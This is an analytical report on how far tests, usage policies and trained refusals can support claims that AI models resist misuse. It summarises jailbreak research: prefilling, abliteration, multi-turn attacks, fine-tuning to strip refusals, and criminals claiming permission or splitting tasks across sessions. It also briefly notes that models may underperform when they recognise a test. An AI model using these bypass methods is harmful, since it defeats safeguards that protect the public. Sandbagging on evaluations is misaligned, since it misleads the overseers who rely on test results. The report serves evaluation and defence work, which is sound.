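A developer that runs 300 trials and sees no successes can say that the success rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. A model that succeeds once in every thousand attempts would still produce no successes in 300 trials 74% of the time (0.999^300 ≈ 0.74). If users then made 10,000 attempts, they could expect about ten successes. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 trials without a success.

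Running 3,000 trials costs little for a short question but may be impractical for a long task. At $168 a run, 3,000 runs on Zero Energy would cost about $500,000 in computing, and at 15.4 hours each, doing them one after another would take more than five years. Testers therefore run such tasks far fewer times. GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 runs, and 12 failures in a row would show only that a model's success rate was below about 22%.

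The total can also mislead when it covers many different tasks. M2's developer might run each of its 50 malware tasks six times and report 300 failures out of 300. This supports a claim that the average success rate over those tasks is below about 1%. But an attacker may want only one particular kind of program, and six failures in six trials on a single task are compatible with a success rate of up to 39% on that task.

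### Attackers who learn from their failures

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. That may be reasonable for an automated test that gives a model the same task in the same way 300 times. But when an attacker's request fails, they reword it, divide the task into smaller ones or look up what worked for someone else, so the chance of success can rise from one attempt to the next. The 301st attempt might use a method that none of the first 300 used, and then the earlier failures are little evidence that it will fail too.

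Testers' attempts can be related too. If one tester sends 300 slight variations of a poor prompt, they may all fail for the same reason, so the developer learns about only one approach. Models may also underperform when they recognise a test, making their success rate lower than in real use.

One partial remedy is to count people instead of prompts. M2's developer could treat everything that one tester does in four weeks with $1,000 as a single trial, during which the tester can learn and change methods. If the testers work separately and resemble the attackers in the claim, the formula applies again, but it gives much less assurance. Ten testers who all fail show only that fewer than about 26% of such people would succeed. Showing that fewer than 5% would succeed takes 59 testers who all fail, or more than four years of work in total.

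A developer that doesn't have the resources to do this has to rely on other evidence, such as how close the testers came. If they completed one step out of 32, the developer has more reason for confidence than if they completed 30. It can also point to any advantages its testers had over the attackers, such as access to the weights.

### Deciding how many trials to run

Many evaluations don't make this calculation. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, applied its statistical methods to published evaluation data and found that several widely cited evaluations that reported no dangerous capability had too few trials to support the policy claims that came with them, though the models may well have been harmless.

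Their approach puts the burden of proof on the developer. It starts from a success rate that would be unacceptable, say 1%, and the assumption that the model's true rate is at least that high. The developer then has to collect enough failures to reject this assumption. The test can allow for a few successes, but each one increases the number of trials needed. Showing a rate below 1% takes about 300 trials if the model never succeeds and about 470 if it succeeds once.

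Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also describe a sequential test, which saves trials by checking the results along the way. The developer names two success rates in advance, for example an unacceptable 1% and a tolerable 0.1%. After every trial, it calculates how much better one rate explains the results than the other. A failure slightly favours the 0.1% rate, while a success makes the 1% rate ten times more plausible relative to it. The test ends when the evidence for either rate reaches a limit the developer set beforehand. If the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed-length test with the same guarantees. The developer can't rely on those guarantees if it instead stops whenever the results look good.

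The AI Security Institute has released a tool called optstop that uses a related principle. It continues an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. For expensive tasks such as simulated networks, the savings could determine whether a test is affordable.

Testing for many dangerous abilities at once requires even more trials. Suppose a developer checks 20 abilities and accepts a 5% chance of wrongly clearing each one. If the model had all 20 at exactly the unacceptable rate, the chance of wrongly clearing at least one would be 64%. The simplest correction that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of abilities. The accepted chance of error for each ability falls to 0.25%, and showing a rate below 1% then takes about 600 clean trials per ability instead of 300, or 12,000 in total. All these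 calculations assume independent trials, so running more of them doesn't protect a claim against an attacker who tries something new.

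## Claims that rest on a usage policy

A claim that rests only on a usage policy needs no trials of this kind, because it describes the developer's conduct rather than what the model can do. M2's developer promised to prohibit all customers from writing malware and to close an account within seven days of confirming a violation.

Real policies often commit developers to less than this. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the company "may" warn a suspected violator, or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access, but it doesn't have to close any particular account. Anthropic also reserves the right to agree to different restrictions with some government customers, so it would have to check those contracts before claiming that its terms prohibit a use for every customer.

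### What developers forbid

Kevin Klyman's 2024 survey *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* counted 127 distinct restrictions across the policies of 30 developers, and found that developers rarely disclosed how they enforced them. The large companies agree on prohibiting the worst uses, such as developing biological weapons, but differ in the exceptions they allow. Google's December 2024 policy permits exceptions for educational, scientific or artistic purposes, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm. OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibits automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. Anthropic's similar rule specifies that the reviewer must be qualified and have the authority to change the model's recommendation.

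Policies also change while the model stays the same. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of the changes that took effect on 12 November clarified existing rules. The company moved its prohibitions on fake accounts and fabricated news sites from several sections into one. Other changes altered what customers may do. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that campaigns no longer face a blanket ban on using Claude for personalised vote targeting. A statement that Anthropic forbids all such targeting would have been true on 11 November and false the next day, so a claim that relies on a policy should name the version.

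### How enforcement works and where it fails

Enforcement of a usage policy starts with its terms. These mainly restrain people who would rather keep their account than break a rule, such as a company that reads the terms carefully because it wants a good relationship with its supplier. They do little to stop criminals, who will accept the terms and break them anyway.

Anthropic checks the identity of people who need looser filters for security or life-science work, but most users don't go through these checks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes propagandists who hid behind foreign phone numbers, rotated accounts and services that masked their internet addresses. Other attackers stole API keys, the credentials that identify a customer's software, so that their requests appeared to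 come from the legitimate owner. A developer may also never have collected the information a rule depends on, such as users' nationality. When the US government barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company shut them off for everyone.

Investigators need a record of what the user did. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer doesn't keep their prompts and answers. A filter can still check those requests as they pass, but an investigator who learns of an attack a week later has no record to read. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says the company required 30 days' retention of customer data for Claude Fable 5 so that it could investigate jailbreaks, and acknowledges that this change carried "real costs" with customers.

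Even if the logs are complete, somebody has to notice the violation. Classifiers can flag suspicious conversations for investigators, but each request may look ordinary. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to score a radio station's staff partly on their political loyalty. When Claude flagged the political weighting, he relabelled it in neutral terms and kept the scoring. Anthropic first identified the operator's network after a tip from outside researchers.

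The developer can close an account once it has confirmed a violation. Anthropic forbids banned users to return through another account, but it can enforce this only if it recognises them. One Russian-speaking criminal broke into an AI vendor's systems, stole its API keys and automatically switched his own work onto them. Fraudulent resellers do something similar on a larger scale, replacing stolen keys as they run out. Cancelling a stolen key also cuts off the victim, and the thief may have another key.

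The last step is referral to the authorities. Anthropic commits to reporting child sexual abuse material and shares intelligence about other cases "where appropriate". A referral can help victims and other companies protect themselves, but it is less likely to lead to a trial when the suspects are abroad or work for a government. Anthropic identified two members of one espionage group as undergraduates at a Chinese university, and its evidence on another group was consistent with public reporting that linked that group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking operation.

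### What misuse reports leave out

Such reports show that developers find and act on violations. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. Anthropic published three reports in 2025, and its September 2026 report covers hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, weapons and other misuse.

They also show how much a user can do before the ban. In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks. Anthropic found that the campaign ran entirely on stolen API keys. The hacktivist targeted 42 organisations, broke into at least 14 and built a searchable database for exposing people linked to a political movement. In a separate case, criminals used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French advertising agency published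 at least 8,913 articles on some 70 fake news sites before Anthropic removed its account. Anthropic describes this as an early disruption because the sites had attracted few real readers, but the service had already produced thousands of articles for the agency.

None of this shows how many violations the company missed. Anthropic selects the most notable and novel cases for its report, and says they aren't typical. It can't include violations it never detected, and a thief who blends into a customer's normal traffic is among the hardest to detect. Anthropic reports finding no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models. Their stronger safeguards may well explain this, but the company would have reported the same thing if hacking had gone undetected. A rise in bans is equally ambiguous, because it could come from more misuse or better detection.

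A developer could estimate how many violators it misses by hiring people to break the rules. Suppose they do so in 100 accounts, and its investigators, who don't know which accounts these are, catch 60. If the investigators caught 300 real violators over the same period, the real total would be about 300 ÷ 0.6, or 500, so they would have missed about 200. This assumes that real violators are as easy to catch as the hired ones. People with stolen keys and years of practice are probably harder to catch, so the true number missed would be higher.

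### Licences for open weights

Almost none of these steps are possible once a developer publishes the weights. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points out that free tools such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run models on consumer hardware, beyond the monitoring that cloud services allow. If the developer learns of a violation, it can terminate the licence and sue, but the violator still has the weights.

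Meta's licence terms for its Llama models prohibited military uses. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at an institute of the People's Liberation Army, had adapted an early Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for answering military questions. Meta responded that the use was unauthorised and broke its policy. The case came to light because the researchers had published a paper on their work, which a more secretive group would not have done. Meta's remaining option was legal action against institutions tied to a foreign army.

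Some developers don't impose even this limit. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, a standard software licence with no restrictions on use, so it can't point to a licence term that forbids a harmful application. General law applies with or without such a term. Gomes notes that under EU rules, companies that deploy modified models can be liable for defective products. This liability gives businesses a reason to be careful, but it does little about misuse by people who aren't running a business.

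A developer with a restrictive licence can claim that it forbids a use and may sue violators it hears about. It can't claim to act on violations in general, because it has no way to find them.

### The Pentagon contracts

A developer can sometimes see little more of how a closed model is used than of how an open one is. In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense. The two later fell out over how the military could use Claude.

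Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to assemble scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. He also considered current models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that military decisions belonged to the Department of War and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

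The department wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. When Fox News asked for its position (*US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*), the department pointed to a post by Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general. He wrote that the military needed "full access" to any model built into its sensitive systems, and that operational control did not belong to a technology company. The department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred it from defence work. In court, the government argued that Anthropic might withdraw its technology at any time and was likely to add new red lines (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

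The government made the designation under two laws, and courts have split over it. In August 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down the designation under one law as unconstitutional retaliation against a critic. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a court in Washington upheld it under the other law in September, by two votes to one, finding that the department had enough grounds to see a security risk. Neither ruling settles whether the excluded uses would have been prevented.

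To show that it couldn't sabotage the military, Anthropic told the courts that it had no way to control Claude on classified networks. AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) quotes a declaration by Anthropic's Thiyagu Ramasamy that the company had no back door or "kill switch". He added that it couldn't see what military users typed and could update the model only with the government's approval. If so, Anthropic would also have had no direct way to notice that someone was using Claude for mass surveillance. A promise to act on confirmed violations means little if the developer can't confirm any, so compliance would have depended on the department and on whatever Claude had been trained to refuse.

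The terms still had some force, since the department fought hard to remove them. A government ministry has lawyers, auditors and a legislature watching it, and may hesitate to break a contract even if the supplier would never find out. That is a reason to expect compliance from a ministry, but not from an anonymous customer.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department in February 2026. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) criticises unnamed competitors for relying mainly on usage policies, and rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI planned to enforce these exclusions by running the models only in the cloud, behind filters that it controls and can update, and by involving its engineers and safety researchers with security clearances. If the government broke the terms, OpenAI could end the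 contract.

This arrangement gives OpenAI a chance to see violations, which Anthropic said it lacked. But the contract's wording is weaker than the list of exclusions. It permits "all lawful purposes" and rules out independently directing autonomous weapons only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI argues that the agreement ties the department to the laws and policies as they stood at the time, even if they change later. The published clause cites the main directive on autonomous weapons by date, but gives no date for the law, regulation or policy that determines when human control is required.

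OpenAI therefore relies on the technical limit, arguing that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device itself. This is convincing for a drone that must work without a connection, but less so for a system that sends data to a distant server and receives targets back. Filters may also have trouble detecting surveillance, because a request to match two lists of names can look the same whoever is on them. After criticism of the deal, OpenAI and the department added a ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with commercially purchased data. Whether surveillance is deliberate depends on its purpose. OpenAI's cleared staff might be able to ask about that purpose, but a filter could not reliably determine it.

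### What policies do better than filters

A usage policy can treat customers who send identical requests differently, depending on their purpose. Anthropic, for example, forbids breaking into a computer system without permission but allows security testing that the owner has authorised. A filter has to block both requests or allow both, unless someone has checked the authorisation first.

A policy can also regulate what happens after the model has answered. Under Anthropic's 2026 rules, a customer that lets Claude control dangerous machinery must have a qualified person able to stop the machinery at any time. Limits on speed or force must work independently of the model, and the machine must stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection. Anthropic could not enforce all of this with software on its own servers, but an inspector could check compliance by visiting the factory.

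An auditor can also check the developer's own promises. For M2's developer, the auditor would first read the customer contracts for exemptions, then draw a random sample of confirmed violations and compare the date each was confirmed with the date the account closed. The formula for a run of failures works well here because the auditor chooses the cases at random and nobody is adapting to the test. If all 59 accounts in a sample closed within seven days, the share that closed late is probably below 5%.

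An auditor can start with published figures. Anthropic, for example, reports on enforcement and complaints for some features of Claude.ai under the EU's Digital Services Act. But the auditor would need the individual records behind those totals. The auditor should also examine cases that the developer flagged but never resolved, because the seven-day deadline for M2's developer starts only when it confirms a violation, and it could keep a perfect record by confirming very few.

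## Claims that rest on trained refusals

A claim based on trained refusals, unlike one about a usage policy, is about what the model does when asked, so anyone who can use the model can test it. The simplest tests send harmful requests to the unchanged model, first plainly and then as persistently as a real attacker would. If the model is open-weight or customers can fine-tune it, testers also have to change the weights and repeat the requests.

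### How developers train refusals

Developers mostly use two methods to train models to refuse, according to *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026). In supervised fine-tuning, the developer pairs harmful requests with written refusals and trains the model to predict each refusal word by word. In preference training, the developer supplies a harmful answer and a refusal to the same request, then trains the model to make the refusal more likely relative to the harmful answer.

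Researchers can measure what this training changes. Before it writes each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the trained model gives token x the probability P(x) and the original model gives it Q(x), the difference between them at that position is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

The sum runs over all possible tokens, and D is zero when the two models agree. Suppose the trained model begins its answer with "I", as in "I can't help with that", 90% of the time, and the original model does 10% of the time. If we treat all other openings as one token, D is about 1.8. After "I can't help with", both models will almost certainly write "that", so D falls to nearly zero.

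In 2024, Qi and colleagues compared models before and after refusal training. According to *ShallowDefend* (2026), they found that the trained model differs from the original almost exclusively in the first few tokens of its answer. If an attacker gets the model past those tokens, refusal training has little effect on the rest of the answer. One way to do this is prefilling, in which the attacker supplies the beginning of the answer and lets the model continue.

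*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers an explanation for why refusal training concentrates on the opening of an answer. A language model tends to continue in the direction its text has already taken, so even before this training it will finish a refusal that someone else has started. The later words of a sample refusal therefore teach it very little. The same tendency can also lead the model to continue harmful text inserted partway through an answer.

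*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found an internal signal that content is harmful, which persists throughout the model's answer and which researchers can read at certain marker tokens. Developers may be able to make better use of that signal. *ShallowDefend* describes a model trained to assess a request before deciding whether to answer. The effects of its training are spread across the assessment and peak near the decision, so shallowness seems to come from the usual way of training refusals rather than from refusals themselves.

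### The direction that controls refusal

A second line of research looks at the model's internal activity. At each layer, this activity is a list of thousands of numbers, and researchers call a fixed pattern of changes to those numbers a "direction". Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction largely controlled refusal. *Minionese* (2026) recounts that models stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers removed this direction, and refused harmless ones when they added it.

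Later work has complicated this result. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found families of directions that control refusal, spanning up to five dimensions in every model tested. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of unclear requests. Each kind had its own direction, but they shared a common core. *Minionese* also describes work by Zhao and colleagues that separated the direction for harmfulness from the one for refusal. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model's internal activity still marked the request as harmful.

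These revisions matter to anyone trying to improve refusals, but they do little to help a developer that has published its model's weights, because an attacker can remove enough of the refusal behavior to succeed without fully understanding how it works. Anyone with the weights can do this permanently and without any training, using a technique called abliteration.

### How refusals hold up against determined prompting

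Ordinary refusal training works fairly well against people who simply ask. Kuo and colleagues sent plain harmful requests from three standard test sets to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. It gave harmful answers to 13%, 5% and 7% of the requests in the three sets. A developer could truthfully report that the model refused or otherwise failed to help with about nine in ten requests.

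Attackers who know how a defence works do much better. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They designed or tuned their attacks for each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Many of the 12 were filters or protections against prompt injection, where hidden instructions in a document or web page hijack an AI system. The defence most relevant to trained refusals is Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to disrupt the internal activity behind harmful answers. An automated attacker that learned from its failures got past it on every request in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

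Nasr and colleagues trace the failure to training against a fixed collection of attacks. The model learns to resist those attacks, but the next attacker uses a different one. Image-recognition researchers had found the same problem years earlier. Human testers also remain useful. Nasr and colleagues compared an automated search with the combined results of more than 500 contest participants. In the scenarios they compared, the search succeeded in 69% and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

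These results refute the claim that a refusal withstands any attacker, but they leave open whether it withstands a non-expert with $1,000. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing resources because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much that would cost. A non-expert who can't devise a jailbreak may also be able to ask a different AI model to do it. An updated survey, *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), describes an experiment by Hagendorff and colleagues in which off-the-shelf reasoning models planned and held the conversations themselves, jailbreaking other models with an overall success rate of 97%.

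### Success depends on attempts and on the judge

A refusal rate measured with one attempt per request is weak evidence of how often a model will hold out against a hundred attempts. Suppose two models each answer 1% of harmful requests on the first attempt. The first has a 1% chance of answering each request on every attempt. The second always answers the same 1% of requests and always refuses the rest. After 100 attempts at each request, the first model will have answered about 63% of the requests at least once (1 − 0.99^100), and the second will have answered 1%.

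Real models fall in between, so the shape of the curve depends on how much the requests differ in difficulty. Earlier research on repeated attempts found that success followed a power law, a simple curve that would let a developer predict the result of many attempts from a few. But *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds no clean power law, and suggests that a faster rise others saw at high numbers of attempts may be due to the limited size of their datasets. Until researchers agree on the curve, a developer whose claim covers 1,000 attempts should run all 1,000 rather than extrapolate from 100.

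The figures also depend on who decides that an attack succeeded. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, ran five published jailbreak methods under the same conditions. All five use conversations of several turns, and an AI judge scores the answers. Zhang and colleagues first gave each method the budget and judge from its original paper, with up to 50 exchanges per request. They then limited the attackers to ten exchanges, required three judges to agree, or did both. These are the shares of 159 HarmBench requests on which each method succeeded against GPT-5:

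| Attack method | Original budget and judge | Ten exchanges | Three judges agree | Both restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24% | 25% | 19% | 18% |
| Chain of Attack | 81% | 46% | 21% | 11% |
| ActorBreaker | 35% | 15% | 26% | 11% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71% | 65% | 12% | 8% |
| X-Teaming | 57% | 32% | 38% | 25% |

The same method gives both 81% and 11% for GPT-5, so a writer could choose a figure to alarm or reassure readers. For a claim like M2's, the column with the full budget and three judges is the most relevant. An attacker with four weeks has time for far more than ten exchanges, but gains nothing from an answer that only a lenient judge would call harmful. Even three AI judges can't tell whether a program works, which is why M2's developer counts only programs that run.

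GPT-5 resisted better than the older GPT-4o, on which the best method succeeded 67% of the time under both restrictions. The difference may come from better refusals or from filters. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results for closed models may reflect the provider's safeguards as well as the model.

Newer models still vary widely in how well their refusals hold up. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) applied X-Teaming to the same 159 requests. Within five turns, it succeeded on 14% of them with GPT-5.6 Luna, 24% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 47% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Continuing the failed attempts for five more turns, in an improved way, raised these figures to 34%, 43% and 64%. A developer that stopped testing GPT-5.6 Luna after five turns would have missed more than half of the successes.

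### Whether long conversations are more dangerous

Many safety tests score a model's answer to a single prompt. If attackers do much better in conversation, such tests overstate how well refusals work. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared single prompts with conversations on the same harmful aims and found that conversations exposed more weaknesses. But its single prompts came from one automated tool, and a stronger tool might have narrowed the gap.

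Two other independent studies found that giving attackers more turns had a smaller or narrower effect. In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), an AI attacker tried to manipulate another AI system into misusing its tools. Its peak success rate was 73% with single messages and 77% with conversations of up to three turns. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether attackers could get AI agents to make payments they shouldn't. Having several turns raised successes from 1 in 2,184 attempts to 112 in 2,183 for attacks based on forged data, but made little difference for other kinds of attack. Both studies concern agents with tools, so their results may not apply to someone asking a chatbot for dangerous information.

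The largest comparison of single-prompt and conversational attacks comes from Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has an interest in finding weaknesses. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 attacks in conversation. The success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 2% with single prompts to 11% in conversation, against GPT-5.4 from 3% to 25%, and against Gemini 3 Pro from 18% to 73%. But attacks on all three Amazon models succeeded less often in conversation, by 35 percentage points for one of them, so the two sets of attacks probably differed in more than the number of turns.

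An attacker in a conversation can try again after a refusal, which a single-prompt attack does not allow, so some of the apparent effect of conversation may come from the extra attempts. Wei and colleagues tested this indirectly by taking successful attacks, dropping the earliest messages and sending the rest to the model in a new conversation. On average, about half of the original messages were enough to get equally far. The early messages may only have helped the attacker work out what to send later. If so, someone who copies a long attack may be able to use a shorter version.

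### What real attackers typed

Laboratory attacks can be much more elaborate than those criminals use. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, collected prompt logs from hackers' machines that ran coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The hackers had accidentally exposed the logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

Cybercriminals rarely needed sophisticated methods. They often got past a model's refusal by claiming that they had permission to do the work or were taking part in an ethical hacking competition. Some opened a new session halfway through a task. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* reports that others divided their projects into pieces that looked harmless individually. Talos concluded that the guardrails "did not provide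 much protection".

The logs come from people using complete services, so any filters around the models failed along with the refusals. The logs can't be used to calculate a success rate, because Talos saw only hackers who were careless enough to expose their files, and anyone who gave up after the first refusal would have left little to find. But the study shows how little effort an attack can take. If M2's testers spent four weeks on elaborate jailbreaks and never claimed to have permission, they skipped one of the methods that real attackers use most.

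Hackers who got past the refusals didn't always get what they wanted. Axios reports that experienced hackers used the models to find unknown software flaws, while novices struggled to do more than build the tools for an attack. But one French-speaking hacker, whom Cisco judged to be a novice or intermediate developer, built an automated system around a known flaw. It scanned 9,180 computers and collected passwords and source code from 54 of them.

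### What a few training examples can undo

An attacker who can fine-tune a model can remove its refusals instead of writing prompts to get around them. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, and the model then followed nearly any harmful instruction. Ten examples can't teach a model much about weapons or hacking, but they can be enough to remove a refusal because, as Kuo and colleagues point out, the model has already learned a great deal of harmful material in pre-training.

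Researchers have since found ways around the screening that providers apply to customers' training examples. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks whose training data doesn't trigger the provider's checks, in some cases because only a small part of it is harmful. Halawi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-4 on data that looked harmless, and the resulting model acted on harmful instructions 99% of the time. Davies and colleagues (2025) argued that defences that examine each item separately have fundamental limits, because every item can look innocent by itself. A provider may since have fixed a particular weakness, but a claim about refusals shouldn't extend to customers with fine-tuning access unless the developer has tested whether fine-tuning can remove the refusals.

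Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. Hossain and colleagues trained models on harmless data, as a company might when adapting a model to its own documents, and found that the models became more willing to answer harmful requests. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious attacks. The company might never notice the change, because it would have no reason to test the model with harmful requests.

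The same study is the broadest test of deliberate attacks on open-weight models. Hossain and colleagues used nine kinds of tampering on 21 models with up to eight billion weights, and tried 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model. For every model, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74. Bigger models, which they tested less extensively, were no more resistant. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 after training on only 64 harmful examples.

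Hossain and colleagues counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. When they maximised harmfulness alone, one version of Qwen3-8B agreed to harmful requests but fell from 59% to 18% on the general test. Such a model may be of little use to a criminal, so a tester who reports only how often a tampered model complies may exaggerate the danger.

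### Training meant to survive tampering

Several groups have tried to train refusals that survive fine-tuning. One method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), simulates the attack during training. At each step, the algorithm fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data and measures how strongly the copy still tends to refuse. It then adjusts the original weights so that the next attacked copy will refuse more. A second part of the training is meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities.

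SEAM is designed to make an attack damage the model. Fine-tuning uses a gradient, which gives the change to the weights that would most improve the model at a task. SEAM trains the model so that the gradients for harmful and ordinary answers are pushed towards opposite directions. An attacker who then fine-tunes the model to improve its harmful answers should make it worse at everything else. RepNoise instead disrupts the model's internal representations of harmful material so that fine-tuning has less to build on.

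In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues tested such defences with attacks that involve no fine-tuning. They trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with TAR and SEAM and then used prefilling, abliteration or both. The table gives the share of requests that each version answered harmfully, before and after abliteration:

| Version of the model | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
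| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
| TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM improved the response to plain requests but gave little protection once the refusal direction was removed. TAR appears to have held up better, though its results are inconsistent. Elsewhere in the paper, the figure after abliteration is 77% on HarmBench and, in a separate experiment, 83% on BeaverTails. Prefilling alone raised the rates on this model by at most nine points. Kuo and colleagues used a simple, fixed opening, and a better one might have raised them further. Still, the result suggests that this model's refusals depend on more than the first few words of its response.

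The abliteration figures apply to a persistent attacker, because Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 versions of the change and counted a request as answered if any version worked. When they used a single version, chosen in advance by testing on other requests, the rate for SEAM on BeaverTails was 58% instead of 73%. Even with repeated attempts, the attack takes little compute because it involves no training.

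The defences also had limited success against the fine-tuning they were built to resist. In a further test on BeaverTails, fine-tuning attacks succeeded 77% of the time against the ordinary model, 76% against RepNoise, 73% against SEAM and 50% against TAR. Hossain and colleagues tested seven defences and found that most barely changed the outcome of a full-strength attack.

Casper and colleagues found the same gap across the wider literature. Developers of tamper-resistant training often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but in outside tests the best methods last several hundred. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a defence could improve tenfold and still not deter anyone who has suitable training data.

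Defenses that offer some protection can also make a model less useful. In Kuo and colleagues' tests, TAR reduced the model's score on a broad knowledge test from 68% to 47%. The version of TAR that Hossain and colleagues downloaded from its creators scored 18% on a harder test, where the ordinary model scored 45%. Some of its apparent safety may come from a general loss of knowledge. Kuo and colleagues also trained a small Gemma model to withstand abliteration directly. This cut the attack's success rate from 93% to 49%, but the model then refused 11% of harmless instructions, up from none.

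Tamper-resistant training may be more useful against weak attacks. Hossain and colleagues tested an attack with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. After they tuned a defence called Booster against this attack, Qwen3-8B scored 0.07 instead of 0.56. Such a defence could help a company that fine-tunes a model on data containing a few bad examples, but the result doesn't support a claim about someone who has the weights and wants to remove the refusals.

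### The claim that the evidence supports

A developer can claim that its model refuses at a certain rate under certain tests. For M2, with invented figures, the claim might read:

> As of 1 December 2026, the unmodified M2 weights, with no filters running, refused 98% of 1,000 requests for malware when we sent each request once in plain words. When automated attackers had up to 50 exchanges per request, M2 produced a working program for 12% of the requests.

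The second sentence matters more to anyone worried about misuse. A user who is refused can try again within seconds, so 98% is not the chance of stopping a determined person. The two rates also measure different things, because a model can comply and still write a program that doesn't run. Even if every attack had failed, the upper limit on the success rate calculated from those failures would apply only to the kinds of attack the developer had tried.

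The developer should publish the requests or a description of them, the attack methods, the number of attempts and how it judged success. It should also state the model's settings. Conley and Chang found that attacks in conversation succeeded 45 percentage points less often against Grok 4.1 Fast when its reasoning mode was on. A customer who turns that mode off to save money is therefore using a model that is much less likely to resist these attacks.

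The claim no longer holds once anyone changes the weights. Casper and colleagues list several changes besides fine-tuning that can impair a model's safety, including merging it with another model and quantization, which shrinks the model by storing its weights less precisely. People who quantize an open-weight model usually just want it to fit on their computer, but the developer's test results no longer apply to their copy. Others deliberately remove the safeguards, and thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned for this purpose are already in circulation.

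### Why developers still train refusals

Refusals still have some value. They take little extra effort to add, because developers fine-tune their models anyway and can include refusals in the same training. Unlike a separate classifier, they don't require running another model on each request, and they stay in place when someone downloads the weights and uses them unaltered.

Trained refusals are most useful against people who aren't trying very hard to get around them. The small Llama model whose refusals Kuo and colleagues easily bypassed had given harmful answers to only 5% to 13% of plain requests. A teenager acting on impulse, or someone who asks a dangerous question out of curiosity, may well give up after a refusal. In a service with millions of users, refusals could therefore prevent a great deal of harm even if every expert could bypass them.

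A refusal can also depend on context. A model can explain to a student how a type of malware works, but decline to write it for someone who has just named a target. It can also offer a safer alternative or answer only part of a request. But it has to rely on what the user tells it, and the hackers in Talos's logs exploited this. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that he had hoped for more protection, but acknowledged that the models also have to support people who look for software flaws for a living.

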